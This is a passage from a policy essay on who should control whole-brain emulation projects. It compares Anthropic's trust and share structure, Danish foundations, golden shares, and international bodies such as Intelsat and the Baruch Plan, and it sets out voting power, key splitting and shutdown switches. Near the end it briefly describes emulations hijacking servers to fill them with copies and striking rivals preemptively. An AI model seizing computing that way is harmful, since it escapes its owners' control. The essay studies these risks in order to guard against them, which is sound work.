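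Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, asking the court to undo its restructuring and remove Altman. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about time limits, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. A three-year limit would help someone who quietly changed the terms of a scan collection, because the donors are dead and their families may not look at the accounts for decades.

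### Anthropic

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2020, is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trustees can choose a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority. Their appointees include Reed Hastings of Netflix. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and can only replace the directors who could.

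Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to the forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). In January 2026 they added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and in July Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Electing their own successors keeps investors from choosing the trustees, but it also lets a weak group of trustees choose the next one. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, it can be enforced in court by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The people the trustees oversee can therefore sue them, but the public they are supposed to serve cannot.

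The trust nominally controlled the board before Anthropic listed its shares. According to loops, the trust held four of the seven seats in early October 2026, but one of the four was empty. That left three directors on each side, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the offering closed the next day. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the new structure:

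- Public investors hold Class A shares, with one vote each.
- A single Class F share belongs to a company run by seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.
- The trust's Class T share elects and removes a majority of the board.
- Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which vote only on a few matters.

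Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the founders' own holdings at about 1.7 billion shares, including some options. That is around 9 per cent of the company, which is valued at $1.5 trillion at the offering price. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* concludes that any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes. Four people is a small group, but requiring them to agree is better than letting one founder control a company alone.

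The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on a director it can't appoint alone. The trust elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent but exempts "controlled" companies, and Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, which gives a founder a say over the seventh director.

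Anthropic had said from the start that sufficiently large majorities of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' agreement, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that it had not published the details. Loops found no such override in the company's charter before the listing and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is private. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the new filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left, and he thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

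In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, and the trust did not prevent this. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported that Oliver Hart, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts, was among those who signed a statement in November accusing the company of retreating from its promises. The trustees may have thought the change was right. If they didn't, their only formal remedy was to replace directors.

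Ordinary investors can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but the company still depends on some of its shareholders. Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia, which all sell chips or cloud computing, took part in a $26 billion private share sale alongside the listing, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. A supplier on that scale can influence the company without a vote. An emulation project would be in the same position if it rented its computers from one of its investors.

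Two of these rules would also work badly in an emulation company. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the Class F share lapses after a long transition once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. If the law treated a founder's copy as the founder, the share might never lapse. If copies could receive employee shares, the founders could start enough loyal copies to win the employees' vote and overrule the trustees.

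### Danish foundations

Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28 per cent of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but 77 per cent of the votes, and its charter forbids it from selling the shares that give it control. In October 2025, after competitors had taken much of the company's market, the foundation demanded a wider change of directors than the board would accept. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over as chair of the board. So a foundation can remove a board within weeks. But this one acted for commercial reasons, and its chair now leads the board he is supposed to oversee.

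The Carlsberg Foundation has the best method of choosing trustees. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set it up in 1876, and the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects five of its own members as the foundation's directors. The brewery's managers and investors have no say. But the foundation has loosened its ownership rules to let the brewery grow. Its charter once required it to own more than half of Carlsberg's capital. In 2007 it changed the requirement to a quarter of the capital and a majority of the votes, and the next year Carlsberg sold new shares to help buy part of a British brewer.

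Steen Thomsen and colleagues at Copenhagen Business School found in 2018 that Danish companies owned by foundations survived longer than comparable companies, changed their managers less often and borrowed less. That is encouraging for a custodian that may have to last for decades. But foundation ownership may not be the cause, because founders probably give foundations their healthier businesses. Long-lived, foundation-owned companies also don't always behave well. In 2023 the British drug industry's trade association suspended Novo Nordisk for two years after it paid for weight-loss courses for health professionals without making its involvement clear.

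Trustees may also decide to sell. In 2002 the trust that controlled the chocolate maker Hershey for the benefit of a school for poor children invited bids for the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to halt the sale, and the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley. Hershey's workers and local residents had protested, and the attorney general was running for governor. A proposal to sell 500 stored brain scans might not attract the same public and political attention.

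### Golden shares

When Britain privatised state companies in the 1980s, the government often kept a special share worth £1, known as a golden share. It typically prevented any single investor from holding more than 15 per cent of the company, but only while ministers chose to keep it. In 1989, more than a year before the golden share in Jaguar was due to expire, the government gave it up so that Ford could buy the company.

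The government also had a golden share in BAA, the airport company it privatised in 1987. Nobody could hold more than 15 per cent of the votes, and BAA needed a minister's consent to sell certain airports. In May 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled that these rules illegally restricted the free movement of capital, because they discouraged investors from other member states. The court rejected Britain's argument that it was only using ordinary company law, as any private shareholder might, since private companies don't normally need a minister's approval for such sales. A group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006.

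Golden shares can be legal in the EU. In 2002 the European Court of Justice upheld Belgium's vetoes over two energy companies. The vetoes covered only listed strategic assets, the minister had to object within a set time and give reasons, and the companies could challenge the decision in court. An EU government that wanted a veto over an emulation project could follow that example.

The US government took a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, as a condition of allowing Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company for about $14.9 billion. The share pays no dividends, but it lets the government appoint one director and block certain decisions, including moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending jobs abroad and cutting promised investment. The charter gives this veto to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. Within months, US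 Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected.

Keeping a plant open is popular, and the episode shows that the veto works. But a government that can block ordinary business decisions can also withhold consent until the company does something else for it. A president with a veto over where templates go could demand access to one in exchange for approving a new data centre.

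Bankruptcy is another gap in these protections. In 2016 a Delaware court refused to let a lender use a golden share to block a company's bankruptcy filing. Once a company has filed, the law directs its managers or a trustee towards paying creditors, and a shareholder's veto may have little effect.

### The institute under each form

Suppose the institute with 500 scans adopted each form in turn.

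| Form | Investors want more profit | Staff threaten to leave together | Who picks the overseers | Somebody bids for the scans | The state wants control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | They can't outvote the board but can withhold money | The board may have to give in | Usually the board itself | The board can refuse, and an attorney general can object | Officials who must approve changes can bargain |
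| Appointing trust | They can't take the trust's seats, but may be able to change the trust | Trustees can only change directors | Usually the trustees | Trustees must rely on their directors to refuse | The trust has no special defence |
| Trading foundation | They can't outvote it, though it may need their capital | The foundation may have to give in | The foundation, or an outside body as at Carlsberg | The charter can forbid a sale | A decree overrides the foundation's votes |
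| Public benefit corporation alone | They elect the directors | Directors may have to give in | Shareholders | Shareholders can approve the sale | The public purpose gives no protection |
| Golden share alone | It stops only the listed decisions | It has no effect | Whoever appoints the holder | The holder can veto a sale outside bankruptcy | A state that holds the share already has part of the control |

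On its own, a public benefit corporation is the weakest of the five designs, because a buyer with enough money can buy the votes. A foundation has no shares to sell, so anyone trying to capture it would have to win over its board.

Foundations, trusts and golden shares give little protection against a state acting on its own territory. In July 2023 the Russian government put Baltika, Carlsberg's Russian brewer, under state management by decree. The Carlsberg Foundation's 77 per cent of the votes in Carlsberg did not prevent this.

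### Clauses for an emulation project

The scans and templates should belong to a foundation that does nothing else. A separate company would employ the staff, borrow the money and use the scans under licence, so that its creditors had no claim on them. Software and computers that the company owned would still be open to a buyer, which is why the licence should end if control of the company changes. Copies already at work would pass to another host named in advance. The foundation's charter could then include a ban on transfers:

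> The Foundation may not sell, give away, lend, pledge or exclusively license any scan or template, or let anyone else keep a readable copy. It may transfer the whole collection to a successor bound by this clause, but only if a court and two-thirds of the appointing bodies agree.

The word "pledge" stops a lender from taking the scans if a debt goes unpaid. The ban on readable copies keeps the foundation from ending up like OpenAI's board, whose business partner could carry on without it. The exception is necessary because even an endowed foundation might run out of money.

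Managers and investors should have no part in choosing trustees. Five outside bodies in different countries could each appoint one trustee for a single six-year term, and only a court could remove a trustee, for misconduct. Science academies would be reasonable candidates, but they can lose their independence. In 2019 Hungary's government took away its academy's research institutes. If one of the five bodies fell under political control, it would still appoint only one of the five trustees.

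Amendments, including changes to definitions, should need the same two-thirds of the appointing bodies and a year's public notice. No copy of a founder or trustee should inherit that person's post or votes. Copies that work for the company deserve representation and could elect their own trustee, as long as starting more copies did not produce more trustees.

Donors' families and an advocate for the copies should be able to sue at the foundation's expense. The time limit should start when they learn of a breach, not when it happens. Otherwise, they could no longer challenge a change that had been kept secret for three years.

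Trustees also need a way to enforce their decisions when managers refuse to cooperate. They could hold enough shares of the decryption key to prevent anyone from starting new copies, and pay a small independent team that can keep existing copies running if the staff leave. The board could then dismiss a chief executive without having to reinstate him to keep the copies running.

If a state insists on a golden share, it should cover only changes of control and the movement of files abroad. A public office should hold it, not a named person. The state would have to give written reasons for any veto within 30 days, and a court could overturn the decision. The share should give the state no power to order anyone to start, stop or hand over a copy. Officials could ignore these limits and seize the building, so enough shares of the decryption key have to be held abroad that the state can't decrypt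 the files it seizes.

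## An international authority that builds emulations jointly

Several states could set up a joint authority, a treaty body that runs one emulation project on its members' behalf. If the members owned the authority's building together, a government that seized it would be taking it from all of them, rather than from a few trustees as with a foundation. The authority could hold the scans, the modelling software and the computers, and anyone who captured it would get all three.

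The emulation literature contains one suggestion along these lines, a CERN-scale coalition in the digest by Zanichelli and colleagues. It is one row in a table of possible projects sorted by price, and would bring together governments, philanthropists and companies over about a decade or more, at a cost of $10 billion or more. The suggestion is meant to fund the science, not to prevent capture, and it does not specify who would own the templates or decide how many copies to run. In their full report, Zanichelli and colleagues state that they do not examine ethical and social questions. Designs that address ownership and votes come from atomic energy, satellites and AI, so they apply to emulations only by analogy.

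### Science projects

The laboratories in the Human Genome Project agreed in 1996 to post new DNA sequences within about a day. The founding convention of CERN, the physics laboratory on the border between Switzerland and France, requires it to publish its findings and bars it from military work. If an emulation project published its templates in the same way, anyone seeking to capture the infrastructure could download them.

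CERN's voting system is easier to borrow. Each of its roughly 25 member states has one vote on its council, although Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and the smallest members pay very little. An ordinary vote therefore needs about thirteen states to pass, a larger coalition than most designs require. CERN has worked this way since 1954, but no government has much to gain from capturing a particle collider. If the council controlled templates, a powerful state could try to win over the thirteen members most dependent on its aid or trade.

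The Human Brain Project came closer to emulation, since its best-known aim was to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer. The EU launched it in 2013 as a ten-year programme with a planned budget of more than €1 billion. Over a hundred institutions took part, but a three-person executive committee led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram ran it. In 2014 the leadership cut cognitive neuroscience from the core of its plans. That July, more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project unless the European Commission reviewed its science and management, and hundreds more signed later. Mediators reported in 2015 that Markram chaired the project's decision-making bodies and also sat on the advisory boards he reported to. The project then abolished the executive committee and gave its powers to a larger board.

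Having members in many countries had done little to spread control. The revolt succeeded because the critics had laboratories and salaries elsewhere, and because the Commission controlled the money. A joint authority that employed almost everyone in the field would have far fewer outside critics, and fewer still if copies did most of its research.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that the United Nations own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, because they thought inspections alone would not be enough. Under their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an Atomic Development Authority would have built and run the reactors and the plants that separate bomb material. It would also have owned all uranium mines, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).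 States could still have run harmless power plants under licence.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN's atomic energy commission, presented a harsher version that June. His plan left mining and refining to private companies and called for swift punishment of violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. It would start with a survey of Soviet uranium, with no equivalent American disclosure at that stage. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first destroy all atomic bombs, within three months of the treaty taking effect, and that the Security Council oversee compliance with its veto intact.

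In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the report went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The proposals had effectively failed by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy's *International Control*.

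Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to defeat the plan. Any order of steps left one side exposed. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them more of the Soviet Union than Stalin would risk. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years, so they saw little need to give anything up. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have abandoned it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

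The two sides spent much of their time arguing about the veto. Critics of Baruch, including Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the earlier report, thought the veto hardly mattered. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were.

States could avoid some of these problems by signing an emulation treaty before anyone has a human template. No state would have to give up a lead, and the first inspections would reveal only microscopes and computers. States might still refuse inspections, because the same computers could be running military AI.

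### Intelsat

States built a satellite network together through the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat). *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, describes how the organisation worked. In 1964, two years after the US Congress passed the law that began the process, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements. They invested capital, paid to use the satellites and shared the returns. By 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent.

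Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent, so it could block any decision. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with 12.5 per cent of the votes. On budgets, contracts and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

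A private American company, COMSAT, managed Intelsat's satellite network for its first 15 years. An emulation authority with the same structure would give one state most of the votes and put a company from that state in control of the computers. That company could run copies of emulations without the members' approval.

The other members had accepted these terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. An emulation authority would need a similar cap if votes depended on use. If four states ran 40, 30, 20 and 10 copies and had votes to match, the first could start another 25 and hold 65 of 125 votes, or 52 per cent. It could then approve as many more as it liked.

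The cap did not protect Intelsat from American law. By the 1990s it was losing business to private satellites and fibre-optic cables, and in 2000 Congress required it to privatise, according to the law review article *Communication Breakdown?*. Congress could do this because it could restrict Intelsat's access to the American market. Satellite Today's *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* (2004), an opinion piece, complained that the law let the United States impose its will on the other 145 members. Forethought adds that other rich countries had also lost interest in the treaty system. A private company took over the satellites in 2001, and private equity firms bought that company in 2005.

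Satellites wear out, and customers could switch to a cable. If an emulation authority also passed to new owners, they would have the scans permanently. The treaty would need the same ban on transfers as the foundation's charter, and the ban would have to bind the members even after they dissolved the authority.

### Joint projects for AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that one facility do all advanced AI development while its member states banned such work everywhere else. The site would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, with its computers cut off from the internet. Staff would undergo background checks, work in separate compartments and face prison for leaking secrets. All members would share the benefits, though only vetted experts would do the most sensitive research.

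Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether states would agree to this. They also give no voting rule, so nobody can work out how small a coalition could capture the project. That is a serious omission for a project meant to have no competitors.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a voting rule. The note is unfinished, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would receive votes according to their investment, with 52 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent shared among the other eight. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI.

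Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and whether to amend the treaty. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

The draft treaty attached to the note mentions only the requirement for two-thirds of the votes, not the requirement that six founders agree. Companies could buy non-voting shares from the 23 per cent set aside for later investors. If they bought all of it, and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would hold at least 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes. It could then amend the treaty alone. Requiring six founders to agree would therefore restrain the United States much more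 than requiring two-thirds of the votes.

For emulations, the list of major decisions would also have to include whom to scan, how many copies to start, and what work to give them. Otherwise, the largest member could settle these questions as routine business.

### How much power a vote gives

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index measures power by counting the winning groups that would lose if a particular member left. Suppose four states hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and a decision needs 51. Seven groups of states have enough votes. The state with 40 votes is essential to five of them, the states with 30 and 20 votes are each essential to three, and the state with 10 votes is essential to one. These add up to twelve, so the largest state has 5/12, or about 42 per cent, of the power.

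| | Pass mark 51 | Pass mark 65 | Pass mark 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the state with 40 votes | 42% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Power of the state with 30 votes | 25% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Power of the state with 20 votes | 25% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Power of the state with 10 votes | 8% | 10% | 12.5% |
| States that can block a decision alone | None | The largest | The two largest |
| Fewest states that can pass a decision | 2 | 2 | 3 |

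With a pass mark of 51, the state with 20 votes is as powerful as the one with 30, because either can form a majority with the largest state. Raising the pass mark to 65 gives the largest state a veto, since the other three have only 60 votes combined. But this doesn't make capture much harder, because the two largest states can still pass anything together. Capture requires three states only when the pass mark exceeds 70, and then the two largest states each have a veto.

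A veto over new copies leaves things as they are when states disagree, but a veto over inspections or penalties lets a state that has broken the rules protect itself, which was Baruch's objection. The authority could require 71 votes to scan people, start copies or move files, and far fewer to inspect a site or suspend new work there. An accused state should not vote on its own case. If the largest state were accused, the states with 30 and 10 votes could then find against it with 40 of the remaining 60 votes.

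### When the host state takes the site

Wherever the authority builds its facility, the host country's police and army could seize it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) accepted that, for nuclear plants, a UN guard could be little more than a token. It proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a state that seized those on its own territory would gain no advantage over the rest. Seizure would also be an unmistakable warning, and the report estimated that the state would then need at least a year to make enough bombs to matter in a war, giving the others time to respond.

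Seizing an emulation site would give much less warning than seizing a reactor, because a state that captured readable templates and a working computer could start copies within hours. Emulation sites also differ from reactors in that a reactor in a second country restores the balance between the two countries, while a second readable set of 500 templates only adds another place where someone can misuse the same 500 people.

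The templates would be safer if each country held something the others needed. Scanning could take place in one country and hosting in several others, while the founders split the decryption key among themselves. Forethought's note suggests something similar for AI, where each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Such a split protects stored files but not running copies, which have to be readable inside the chips and need all their chips close together. Each hosting country could therefore keep running the copies already there on its own.

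Forethought's note proposes putting half the project's computers in the United States, partly because the US might not join otherwise. An emulation authority could keep each country's share smaller, but the country with the most chips would then be less interested in joining. A small neutral host such as Singapore might be less tempted to seize the site, but it would find it harder to refuse a demand from a great power.

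The host state can also exclude a partner without seizing anything. In the 1970s Iran lent France about $1 billion for a uranium enrichment plant run by a multinational company, Eurodif, and acquired an indirect share of around 10 per cent. After the 1979 revolution the two governments disputed the contract, and France refused to supply the enriched uranium. Iran's shares gave it no way to collect anything from a plant on French soil. Members of an emulation authority would similarly own part of every copy's work on paper, but the host state would control access to the building and its power supply.

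### Mutual shutdown

The 2026 note would give the leaders of each of the nine founding members a kill switch for the data centres, mainly in case the United States tried to take them over. Having nine switches would make mistakes and threats more likely. If each government had a 2 per cent chance of misusing its switch in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be about 17 per cent. Requiring at least three governments to act together would cut that to 0.06 per cent. A government with its own switch could also use the copies as hostages in an unrelated trade dispute.

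A host state that planned a takeover would probably disconnect the off switches first. A system whose chips need regular permission from abroad, as with the expiring rules proposed for AI chips, would be harder to defeat because cutting the line would also shut down the copies. But a broken cable or a dispute over renewal could stop every copy too, so each permission would have to last for weeks, and a captor could use the copies during that time.

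If the chips only refuse to start new copies when permission runs out, a captor can keep running the copies he has already seized. If the chips delete those copies, people die under a treaty meant to protect them. The least bad choice is probably to pause each copy, save it in encrypted form and send the file to another member's site, where it can restart once the key holders agree. The authority would need to keep spare computers there, and the host state might block the transfer. Regular encrypted backups abroad would limit how much a copy could lose if that happened.

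### Members who leave and states that never join

A state that leaves CERN takes little with it that isn't already published in journals. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 was more dangerous because it had built reactors and trained specialists while a member. The treaty lets members leave on three months' notice.

An emulation authority could keep its templates from a departing state by giving the remaining members new key shares. But the state's scientists would go home knowing how to prepare tissue, trace wiring and fit the rules by which synapses change, and they could take the modelling software with them in a single file. The state could then scan its own citizens. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted the same division for nuclear technology, with physical plants moving on a schedule that the members controlled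 while knowledge gradually became general. A commenter on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop technology spreading out of a joint project, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable.

Hausenloy and colleagues would bind staff with secrecy agreements and bar them from similar work afterwards. But the courts of a state that has just withdrawn are unlikely to enforce these agreements. A longer notice period would help, perhaps two years, during which the departing state's staff lost access to new work. The authority could also divide the software among teams so that no one country's scientists knew all of it, though this would slow the research.

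The record on rivals is mixed. In 1971 the Soviet Union launched Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat, but it stayed small, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for over a decade. A rival that thinks its survival is at stake may build the technology itself, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Competition can also come from a firm inside a member country. In 1998 the company Celera set out to sequence the human genome faster than the public project and sell access to the data.

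Forethought's note proposes incentives for countries not to train frontier models without permission. Countries that complied would get cheap access to the project's AI, part of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. The penalty for breaking the rule would be the loss of all AI-related trade. An emulation authority could offer medical research and a share of the copies' earnings, if the copies agreed to the work.

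To enforce these plans, Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal would limit computing to 10²⁴ operations, and the 2026 draft treaty would limit it to 10²⁷. Both limits count only the computing used for training, so they would miss emulations, as the EU and Californian thresholds do. A ban on outside projects would have to cover scanning as well as hosting. Once a copy could run on a couple of servers, a state outside the treaty would need only one stolen template to run its own emulations.

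### A faction among the staff

A single employee can also undermine joint ownership. In the early 1970s, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were developing uranium centrifuges together under a treaty. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, saw the designs when his employer asked him to help translate technical documents. He went to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and used what he had learned to build its enrichment programme. The three governments' votes could not prevent this, because Khan could act without a decision from any of them.

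Stealing a template takes less skill than rebuilding a centrifuge, so the authority would need key shares that its own staff couldn't reach. It could also mix nationalities on every team. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that the Atomic Development Authority recruit internationally, mainly to get good people and keep member states informed. A mixed team might also find it harder to act for one government. It would do less to stop a director whose staff owed their careers to him, if outsiders couldn't see what they were doing.

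Dividing the work into separate compartments, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose, would limit theft, because a technician who saw only one part could steal only that part. But he would also be unable to tell whether his orders belonged to an approved project or a private one, and only a few managers would know enough to raise the alarm. An office with access to every compartment, reporting directly to the member states, could reduce this problem. Its inspectors should come from several countries and have no power to start copies.

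Legal immunity creates a similar conflict. States usually agree that police may not enter an international organisation's buildings without its consent, and that national courts may not hear cases against it. This would help protect a joint authority from seizure by the host state. It would also protect a faction inside the authority, because local police could not search the building and a mistreated copy could not sue in the local court. The director should therefore have no power to refuse searches. The treaty could let any two member states other than the host order a search by their own inspectors.

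CERN's employees can take disputes with their employer to an administrative tribunal at the International Labour Organization. Copies would need a similar tribunal, with the power to order an immediate halt to their mistreatment. They would also need a way to reach it without going through the authority's staff.

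## Spreading the technology widely or holding it centrally

A joint authority would hold the scans, software and computers together and rely on votes and keys to restrain whoever ran them. The opposite approach is to spread the technology so widely that nobody can control it alone. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that whether this is wise depends on computer security. Open methods make emulation safer if those hosting emulations can keep their computers secure, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure.

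Their paper is about emulations. The arguments over having one project or several come mostly from AI and apply by analogy.

### Why stolen computing time matters

Eckersley and Sandberg ask whether owners can enforce property rights in computing time. A thief who hijacks servers today might use them to mine cryptocurrency, which is a nuisance, but an emulation could fill them with copies of itself.

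In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, Eckersley said that a billionaire who leads badly will probably fail, because he has to manage other people. Copies of one emulation share a goal and need less managing, so a thousand times the resources could give them a thousand times the capacity. He also worried that groups of emulations might preemptively attack rivals they feared.

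Being able to steal copies would make striking first much more tempting. Suppose two rival groups run 100 copies each. If either can break into the other's computers and keep them, the first to strike ends up with 200 copies and the other with none. If break-ins usually fail, both groups can wait without much risk.

One of the paper's scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins". In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum, one poster expected other kinds of AI to arrive first and thought those AIs could probably hack or enslave an emulation easily.

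The number of chips needed to run a copy matters here too. If a copy needs 20,000 chips with very fast connections, a thief would have to take over most of a large data centre to run it, and thousands of hijacked home computers would be useless. If it needs 15, the thief would only have to break into two servers.

If owners can protect what they have, openness has clear advantages. More people can check the software, no firm can refuse to license it, and several groups can start at about the same time. Eckersley and Sandberg found some arguments that security is achievable, so they tentatively favoured open scientific methods and free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share.

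### Arriving early

Eckersley and Sandberg's "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" considers scenarios that differ in the order in which computing, scanning and neuroscience mature. It suggests that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. It suggests less confidently that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

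If a laboratory had already scanned 500 people when somebody worked out the last rules for synapses, it could soon emulate 500 different people. A laboratory that had the rules before it scanned anyone would probably start with a single scan. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that copying that person would then be cheaper than scanning anyone else.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) uses 100,000 random scenarios to estimate whether computing, neuroscience or scanning would be ready last. Emulation arrived by 2064 in half of the scenarios where it arrived at all. Computing was last in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. With older data on computing costs, neuroscience was last in 51 per cent.

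If computing is the last of the required technologies to mature, people get plenty of warning from animal models, and the first human emulation needs a computer costing between $1 million and $1 billion. If scanning or neuroscience matures last, cheap computers may already be available. In about a quarter of those cases in Sandberg's model, $1 million would buy enough computing to run several billion copies. Sandberg doubts how much weight such extremes deserve and describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses.

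Supercomputers can already simulate networks with as many neurons as a human brain, although nobody has the data to make one of them a person. This looks more like the scenarios in which neuroscience is the last requirement to be met. If so, each year of delay makes the first copies cheaper and the transition more abrupt. But hurrying would give legislators less time to write rules about scans.

### What exactly to open

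A government or laboratory that favours openness still has to decide what to release, because software, scanning know-how, templates and computing power carry very different risks.

Brain emulation software includes tracing tools, modelling programs and the general rules by which neurons and synapses behave. Publishing it would end the power of a single licensor, which several of the designs discussed so far leave untouched. It would also let outsiders look for backdoors, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that some logins were taking half a second too long. Because the code was open, he could trace the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Somebody had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust in order to plant it, which was possible because the project accepted contributions from outsiders.

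The ability to scan human brains would spread slowly even if laboratories published all their methods, because a human scan needs a factory full of microscopes. Wider knowledge would let more countries scan their own volunteers, so one laboratory's choice of donors would matter less, but it would also help a government that wanted to scan a prisoner.

Computing power differs from the other three because nobody can duplicate a chip by copying a file. Putting chips in many hands makes it harder for one owner to switch off every copy, but it also gives inspectors more buildings to check. If distributing the chips widely turns out badly, a court can at least order the holders to return them.

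A published template is the worst case, because anyone with enough chips could run that person for any purpose, permanently. Limited releases can also fail quickly. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA. About a week later, someone posted it for anyone to download, and a week after that, a programmer had it running on a laptop. *Replication Ethics* suggests that analysis and optimisation might greatly reduce the hardware an emulation needs. Publishing a template would let thousands of people attempt those reductions, which could make hidden copies much harder to find.

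An emulation project could publish its modelling program and still keep every template encrypted under keys split among several holders. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Web browsers follow this principle, since their encryption code is public but reading it doesn't reveal a user's bank password.

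Publishing the emulation software would make stolen scans easier to use, because a thief needs software to turn a scan into a person. Keeping the software closed therefore adds a second layer of protection, but a single firm controls it. A donor might also want to publish her own scan, and the law would have to stop her, because her copies would suffer the consequences.

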